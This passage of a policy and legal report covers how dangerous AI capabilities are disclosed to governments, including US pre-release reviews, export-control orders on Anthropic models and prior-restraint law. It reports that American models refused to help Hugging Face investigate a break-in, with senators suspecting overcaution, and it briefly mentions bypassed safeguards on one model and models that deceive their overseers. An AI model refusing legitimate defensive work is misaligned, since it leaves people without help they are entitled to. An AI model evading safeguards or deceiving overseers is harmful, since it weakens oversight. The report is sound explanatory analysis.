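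Under these rules, a maker that never fixes a flaw can keep it secret indefinitely unless the authorities agree to publication, so the finder loses the main way to pressure the maker. The government learns of the flaw within two days, and critics worry that it could use unpatched flaws for its own hacking.

The rules make no exception for flaws found by AI. A Chinese developer whose model found a flaw in American software could tell the American maker but, unlike Anthropic's partners, could not share the flaw with a group of foreign companies.

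The ministry has also pressured finders who report flaws to the maker first. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. One of the company's engineers had found the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report flaws mainly once attackers are using them, starting on 11 September 2026. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

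The national team must normally pass the report on to its counterparts in other member states where the product is on sale. It can delay this on justified security grounds for as long as strictly necessary, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In rarer cases, ENISA may get only an outline at first, if attackers have used the flaw in only one member state, or if sharing the details would harm that state's essential interests or create an imminent, high security risk.

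Such a delay affects only what the authorities tell one another. The maker must still report within 24 hours, and must also inform affected users. A flaw that Claude finds in a test doesn't trigger the reporting duty until there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A model's ability to find flaws in other companies' software doesn't trigger it, because the Act deals with weaknesses in a product, and this ability isn't a weakness in the model.

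### When there is nothing to patch

Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox, and publishing the details does little harm once users have installed the patch. But if a developer discovers that its model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, it can add filters only to its own model, not to a rival's, and people's vulnerability to the pathogen can't be patched like software. Better vaccines and stricter screening of DNA orders would help, but they would take years and the work of many organisations, so the embargo would have no obvious end point.

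Hacking ability is an easier case because defenders can use it to list separate flaws, each with an owner. This is largely why Anthropic could use coordinated disclosure for the flaws Mythos found. But fixing every listed flaw would not remove the ability, and programmers would keep writing software with new flaws that a model could find.

AI developers also face less pressure to act. Project Zero can threaten to publish because it is independent of the companies whose software it tests. An AI developer usually discovers its own model's capabilities, and would be embarrassed if they became known. An outside evaluator could set a deadline, but only if its contract allowed it to publish.

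*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* tried to adapt the method in 2024. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders, mainly government agencies responsible for a particular kind of risk, so that they had as much time as possible to respond before the public found out. The coordinator thus receives reports as a software owner would, and the defenders' countermeasures take the place of the patch.

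The proposal works through two hypothetical cases. In the first, a developer finds a hacking capability before release, and the government works with AI companies to use it to protect critical infrastructure. In the second, an open-source biological design tool becomes much better at designing pathogens, and the government can only track progress and gradually develop countermeasures. The method carries over well to the hacking case, but in the biological case it offers early warning but no clear date for publication.

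It also identifies several obstacles: tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, finders have reasons not to tell the government, and no agency is clearly responsible for newer risks such as models that deceive their overseers. It recommends that Congress appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements, and that developers prepare their own response plans. The proposal covers only American companies and law, so it would not apply to a capability found by a Chinese developer.

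The United States now has parts of this system, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting rules that the proposal was meant to build on. A newer AI cybersecurity clearinghouse comes closest to the proposed coordinator, though it covers only cybersecurity rather than every dangerous capability. Under SB 53, California receives confidential risk summaries, but the law does not create groups of defenders to act on them.

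Developers have filled some of the gap themselves. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic both found the flaws and coordinated their disclosure, and it chose most of the defenders. It could do this fairly quickly because the makers of important software are well known and already have teams that receive reports of flaws. A developer that discovered a biological capability would have to work out which officials, laboratories and DNA suppliers to warn, and how much it could safely tell each.

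## Voluntary delays agreed with governments

A developer that wants to warn officials about a dangerous capability before telling anyone else needs to know whom to contact and how long the officials will want exclusive access to the model. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 has partly settled these questions since June 2026. Its rules for new models cover only hacking ability, so they would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

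### What the order set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave agencies 60 days to carry out section 3, which deals with new models. They first had to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

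State laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a number a developer can calculate for itself. A developer can't check its own model against a classified threshold. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the threshold may never become public. Developers would have to ask the government whether a model qualifies, which they can do while it is still in development.

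The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", a term the order does not define. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property protection. Under a final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

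Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, that draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed order was otherwise much the same. He said the industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

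### How 30 days can become several months

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does. The table shows two possible head starts for partners, assuming that the government uses all 30 days. The first is a hypothetical 60 days, and the second is the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview in their game between attackers and defenders.

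| Event | Signed order (30 days) | Rejected draft (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets the model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Trusted partners get it | Day 30 | Day 90 |
| Public gets it, if partners have a 60-day head start | Day 90 | Day 150 |
| Public gets it, if partners have a 168-day head start | Day 198 | Day 258 |

The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, so the wait could start before day 0. But the review adds little delay if the developer needs those weeks anyway to finish its safeguards.

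### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order created a separate channel for software flaws. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep different groups' searches for flaws from interfering with each other, confirm the flaws, and decide which to fix first.

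This could help a developer like Anthropic, which has found more flaws than it can check or report. But the order doesn't specify when a flaw should become public, so embargoes are still up to the finder and the software's maker. Latham & Watkins noted that the order also leaves open whether the public could obtain submissions under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and whether the government could use them in enforcement actions. That uncertainty might make a hospital hesitate to describe its own weaknesses.

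The order doesn't expressly forbid the NSA from using a reported flaw for its own hacking abroad. Critics worry that China could use flaws reported under its rules in the same way, but American companies can choose not to take part in the US arrangement.

### Who has to keep quiet

The nondisclosure terms in section 3 protect the developer. Officials who get access to an unreleased model are supposed to keep its secrets from competitors and anyone else who shouldn't have them. The developer can't enforce this through the order, because section 5 says the order creates no rights against the government. The developer would need a separate agreement or have to rely on existing law, which makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without authorisation.

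Outsiders know much less about whether a developer must keep a classified result secret. The order does not expressly require this. It lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an assessment from a classified benchmark may well be classified too. If so, an engineer would normally need a security clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement to see it. An engineer who learned from the NSA that a model had crossed the threshold would probably have to keep this from the public and from colleagues without clearance.

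A developer that had tested the same ability itself could probably still publish its results, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

The limited public evidence suggests that developers can say a fair amount. OpenAI published hacking results for its GPT-5.6 model on the day it restricted access at the government's request. In September, Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He apparently did not reveal what the reviewers had found, and it is unclear whether he could have.

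### A framework that few people have seen

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported two days later, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House previewed the framework to a select group of technology companies that month. Gold (2026) found, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

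The review may not apply to open models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the review covers only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. This would be a large gap, because a developer can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether they had taken part. An outsider who hears nothing about a model therefore can't tell whether it passed, failed or was never reviewed.

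Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under FOIA for the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. The government handed over 132 pages, and the lawsuit continued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the government had redacted nearly everything of interest and that he learned little beyond the names of two officials involved.

By early December the White House had apparently still not published the framework and had turned its public attention to a one-page accord on safety controls and audits, which Trump and six technology companies had signed on 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force and sets no penalties. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee.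 None of these commitments requires a company to wait for a government review before releasing a model. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticizes the accord for leaving unclear when, how and on what grounds the government can intervene.

Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines apply to supervision inside the companies and don't specify how long a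 developer should hold back a model or when the public will hear about one.

### GPT-5.6

The best-documented request came before the framework existed. In late June 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

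Altman told staff about the plan on Wednesday 24 June. He wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. He had also spoken on Wednesday with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials, but Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

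The preview started on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's public statement was milder than Altman's memo and said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives gave a third account, saying that OpenAI sent officials a list and got feedback on it. The executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers, which could mean that they didn't know or that they weren't free to say.

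OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In its launch statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It accepted the process as the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

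The same statement shows that a developer can disclose a lot about a model while delaying its release. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below "critical". Besides the government's request, one reason OpenAI gave for the phased release was that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model.

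Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer their questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would become generally available on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

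OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the first partners got access and about six weeks after the government's previews began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026), so outsiders can't judge whether the wait made the model safer.

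### Why a request is hard to refuse

OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, which led Anthropic to disable the models for everyone. Anthropic had reportedly worked with the government beforehand to find flaws in one of them, and officials had not objected to its planned release. Since this cooperation had not prevented the order, OpenAI had good reason to get a clear answer from every agency that might object later.

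The order's promise of no mandatory licence gave OpenAI little protection. That clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, and it houses CAISI, which tests the models. A company that declines a request from one part of the department could therefore face an order from another.

In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which legal powers it relied on when it told a company to change a model, including cases where officials mentioned possible export controls. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), doesn't allege that anyone threatened OpenAI with export controls, though Lutnick may not have needed to make such a threat after what had happened to Anthropic.

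Refusing could also have hurt the companies more than a delay of a few weeks would. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, and investors would not have liked a sudden loss of customers. The government also buys AI. It had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to The Decoder.

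Officials may since have gained more control over the choice of partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relying on an August CNBC report, describes a government programme, Gold Eagle, that approves the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. If the sources are right, officials now have something closer to a veto than the joint selection described in the order.

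### Agreements with government testing institutes

Developers were giving government testers early access well before the order. The US centre, then under an earlier name, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers can use these versions to see capabilities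 that safeguards would otherwise block.

The confidentiality terms of these agreements don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a developer or the centre can stop the other from publishing a result.

In August, Congress began asking why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. Two former officials said the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this would let the White House alter or suppress findings to please the industry, though others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has had no permanent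 director since the last one resigned after a few months.

The centre still publishes general advice, but the public cannot learn from it what any particular model can do. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with the NSA and CISA on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

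The UK's AI Security Institute has usually tested models before their release, and it published its results on Mythos Preview. Its confidentiality terms with developers don't appear to be public, but its published work lets outsiders check what companies say about their own models.

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 with the British institute until American officials had tested them. The companies launched the models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarised the original report in Politico, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had responded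 to Kelly by publication.

For the second time that month, Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. A few weeks earlier, Altman had told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important.

A request like this can delay information reaching the public as well as the British government. If the American centre tests a model first and publishes nothing, and the British institute gets it late, the developer's account may be the only detailed one at launch. The institute could still test the public version like any other customer, but it would not see what the model can do without its safeguards.

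### Whether the public gets enough in return

Governments have good reasons to want early access. They run systems that attackers target, and they know about threats that developers do not. They can also warn several companies at once without revealing which model prompted the warning. Keeping the threshold secret also has some value. If it were public, an adversary could learn which abilities American officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to fall just short of it.

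A voluntary delay can also start within days and end without a court case. Congress would need much longer to pass a law, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that models can cause trouble in the meantime. The five senators agreed that the government can't be passive. The GPT-5.6 delay was short and left OpenAI free to describe the model's hacking ability, so it is hard to argue that this request hid the danger from the public.

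The same senators thought that unpredictable requests could weaken the United States, because customers who can't tell whether they will have access to an American model next month may choose a Chinese one. Their evidence is rather weak. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic, but this was a reaction to a compulsory order, and a share price is poor evidence of how many customers switched. They also pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its break-in because American models refused to help. The developers' own safeguards caused those refusals, although the senators suspected that fear of the government was making developers too cautious.

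The senators had a stronger point when they asked how a company could challenge a restriction, including whether it would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. A company might have none of these when officials present a restriction as a request, because there is formally no decision to appeal.

Twenty-eight groups from the left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which objects that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench their position. Small developers can't prepare for a review whose rules they haven't seen, and the large companies may have influenced rules that nobody else could comment on.

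A voluntary system is also weakest against a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. Ben Buchanan, who helped write a similar set of pledges in 2023, said the Biden administration knew even then that voluntary promises would not be enough (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). A company can skip the review, and if it does so quietly, the public has no way of knowing.

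The White House could answer many of these objections by publishing the procedure, without revealing the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security, and the senators offered to receive sensitive details in a classified annex. The White House could publish the time limits, how it selects partners, its reasons for asking a company to wait, and the rules on what the company may say in the meantime. A developer could then tell its customers on the first day of a review when it had to end.

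## Government orders to withhold, and their constitutional limits

A developer can refuse a government request, but it must obey an order or persuade a court to set it aside. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models but did not stop the company from discussing them. Other US laws can restrict information itself, though Congress and past presidents designed them for weapons, patents and government secrets. The First Amendment also limits how far officials can use these laws to restrict speech.

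### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, quotes its main terms. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

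Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, unless they were permanent residents. The ban would have allowed American customers to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

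The Commerce Department calls this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. The letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence, and takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

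The administration and Anthropic disagreed about what had prompted the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an official said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the finding narrow and the flaws it exposed minor.

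Anthropic was able to disclose the order that same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived, what it forbade, and what the company believed the government was worried about. The company compared the disputed ability with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and argued that the same standard would halt almost every new model release. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The Commerce Department declined to comment, so for a while the public learned about the order mainly from Anthropic.

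On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that the safeguards against diversion were now appropriate. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic added filters that at first also blocked some routine coding. The order also led to more private disclosure to officials. Anthropic agreed to give the government access to models before release and to share information about misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

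### Was the order lawful?

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* notes that Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

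Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order also covered Canadians, which makes the second power a strange basis for it.

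The larger question is whether using a model over the internet exports anything. Somebody must "release" technology or source code to a foreigner for a transfer inside the United States to count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had also treated using cloud software as outside the export rules.

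The department's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But people can also reverse engineer ordinary software from object code, the version a computer runs, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the department already had this power.

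Rozenshtein still thought the order had a plausible legal framework, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Two Democratic and two Republican representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had skipped a required consultation, what would end the order, and whether other models had the same ability (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that letters imposing such orders need no review by other agencies. He said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of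 the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Four powers over information

Export controls can cover information as well as products. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An engineer who emails an unpublished method for building controlled hacking software to a colleague in Paris might therefore need a licence.

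The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts from the rules unclassified technology that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) applied the exclusion to the act of publishing, so a researcher could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence. The engineer could therefore need permission to share technology privately with a colleague in Paris, but not to publish it. The government can narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for certain computer files used to make guns.

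According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Biden administration added an entry for model weights to the control list in January 2025, the Trump administration never enforced it, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it. The new rule deals with remote access to chips. To restrict a developer's weights now, the department would probably have to send another letter.

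Classification under Executive Order 13526 mostly covers the government's own information, so officials normally can't use it to stop a developer from disclosing its own test results. But a company that accepts a classified contract normally needs approval to publish even unclassified information about that contract, and its cleared staff sign lifelong secrecy agreements like the one the Supreme Court enforced against Frank Snepp.

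The Atomic Energy Act makes all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without any official deciding to classify it. On the government's reading, this includes information produced by a private person with no access to government files. By the same reasoning, a language model could produce Restricted Data by combining facts from public textbooks.

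A model's marked answers to questions about nuclear weapons would reveal a lot about how to build a bomb, because they would show a reader which of the model's statements were correct. An overall score, such as 70%, reveals little about bomb-making. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Claude models for nuclear weapons knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude 4 says that the agency gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and that Anthropic did not publish the results.

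The last power comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the patent office order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. Several thousand of these orders are in force. A developer can avoid one by not applying for a patent, and companies that guard their training methods as trade secrets often do not want to apply.

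| Power | Trigger | Duration | Maximum penalty | Review | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | An item on the control list, or a letter to a company | Until the department lifts the control | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, plus civil penalties | The department; courts on limited grounds | Yes, on access to two models in June 2026 |
| Classification | An official's decision that disclosing government information could damage national security | Usually up to 10 or 25 years, sometimes longer | 10 years in prison for most criminal disclosures; loss of clearance | The agency, then an interagency panel | Yes, on the government's hacking benchmark |
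| Restricted Data | The nuclear content of the information itself | Until the government declassifies it | Life in prison for disclosure meant to harm the United States | A court, if the government sues or prosecutes | It limits what testers can share about nuclear knowledge |
| Invention secrecy order | A patent application whose publication could harm national security | One year, renewable without limit | Two years in prison and a $10,000 fine | The Commerce Secretary; a court can award compensation | No publicly known order on a frontier model |

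U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* limits criminal penalties for export violations to people who act wilfully. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness and can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, before adjustment for inflation, according to University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. A careless mistake involving a model with millions of customers could therefore be very expensive.

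### What courts have allowed

A government order that forbids speech in advance is called a prior restraint. American courts are much more suspicious of it than of punishing speech afterwards, because it keeps the public from judging whether the speech was harmful.

In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration 6–3, about two weeks after the first temporary order halting publication. The majority held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people", a phrase that later judges have used as a test.

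The court did not rule out every prior restraint, or decide whether the government could prosecute the newspapers after publication. Several justices stressed that Congress had passed no law authorising the injunction, which left open how they would rule if it had.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions, and Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, granted one in March. He thought that the article might help a country build the bomb sooner, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could be catastrophic.

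The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the case in September after a local newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the magazine then printed the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional, so the case is weak authority even for restricting nuclear secrets, and weaker for restricting other information.

The third dispute began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and did not provide for adequate review by a court.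 The panel did not decide whether object code is protected.

The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, so Bernstein's best-known victory is not a binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the litigation ended without a final decision on them. EFF, a digital rights group that backed Bernstein, credits its 1990s challenge with helping to establish that code is speech, a principle that other cases also support. It argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns.

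Lutnick's letter had much the same defects as the rules Bernstein challenged, because it set no criteria for getting a licence and no end date. If Lutnick had applied the letter's terms to Anthropic's statements, a court following the panel's reasoning would very likely have struck those terms down.

### A sentence, a method and a set of weights

Few laws, if any, would stop a developer from announcing that its model can break into hospital networks. The announcement doesn't contain the information someone would need to build or use a hacking tool, and publishing it would take it outside the export rules anyway. The government can't normally classify the fact, because the company discovered it itself. An order blocking the announcement would be much like the one the Supreme Court refused to allow in the Pentagon Papers case, and the information at stake would be less secret.

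The government would have a better chance if the company had learned of the ability from a classified test, or had developed the model under a classified contract. The sentence would also be riskier if it concerned nuclear weapons. "Our model knows a lot about bomb design" is probably too vague to be Restricted Data, but naming the design error that the model corrected might be specific enough to qualify.

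The prompts and methods that demonstrate an ability are easier to restrict, though how much easier depends heavily on the subject. If they would lead readers to a workable nuclear design, the government could seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act and rely on the *Progressive* case. No similar law makes knowledge about hacking or biology secret from the moment it is created. Rozenshtein thinks that a model's outputs might count as controlled technology if they enable cyberattacks, so privately sending a foreign colleague the prompts that produce them could perhaps require a licence, though publishing those prompts probably would not.

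The government can sometimes prosecute people after they publish. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime. A developer that publishes a method in order to warn people would lack that intent.

Weights are the easiest of the three to control. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law, because they are a definite item that a company can send abroad and anyone with enough computing power can run. They also have a weaker claim to be speech. The *Bernstein* panel protected source code largely because programmers use it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers do learn from studying weights, so a developer could still argue that they are speech, but a court might treat a ban as a restriction on what the file does.

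The export rules exclude technology that is freely available to everyone, so a developer might need no licence to post its weights online but would need one to send them to a single foreign customer. Commerce could argue that the exclusion protects research papers and was never meant to cover a working model. No court has settled the question, and a letter sent just before an open release would be the obvious test.

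### The case for an order of silence

The government's case for a prior restraint would be strongest if it sought a short delay in publishing a specific method. For example, a developer might plan to publish a technique that lets any comparable model shut down power grids, and the government might ask a judge to block publication for 60 days while grid operators repair their systems.

The government would first have to prove that publication could cause grave harm. Blackouts can kill people, but tests of dangerous abilities are unreliable, and experts can interpret the results very differently. In June, officials considered one finding serious enough to justify withdrawing a model worldwide, while Anthropic thought it showed only abilities that other public models also had.

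The harm would also have to follow directly from publication. The developer could object that an attacker would still need a capable model, a way past its safeguards and access to a grid. This objection is strong if only a few companies have such models and guard them well. It is weaker if anyone can download one, because the remaining steps might then take a few hours.

Another premise is that the order would keep the method secret. The order would bind only one developer, so a rival or an independent researcher could publish the same method the next day, much as others published similar information while *The Progressive* was under an injunction. But the government doesn't need years of secrecy. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone else publishes the method, it has a 55% chance of staying secret for 60 days, and a delay of that length might be worth having.

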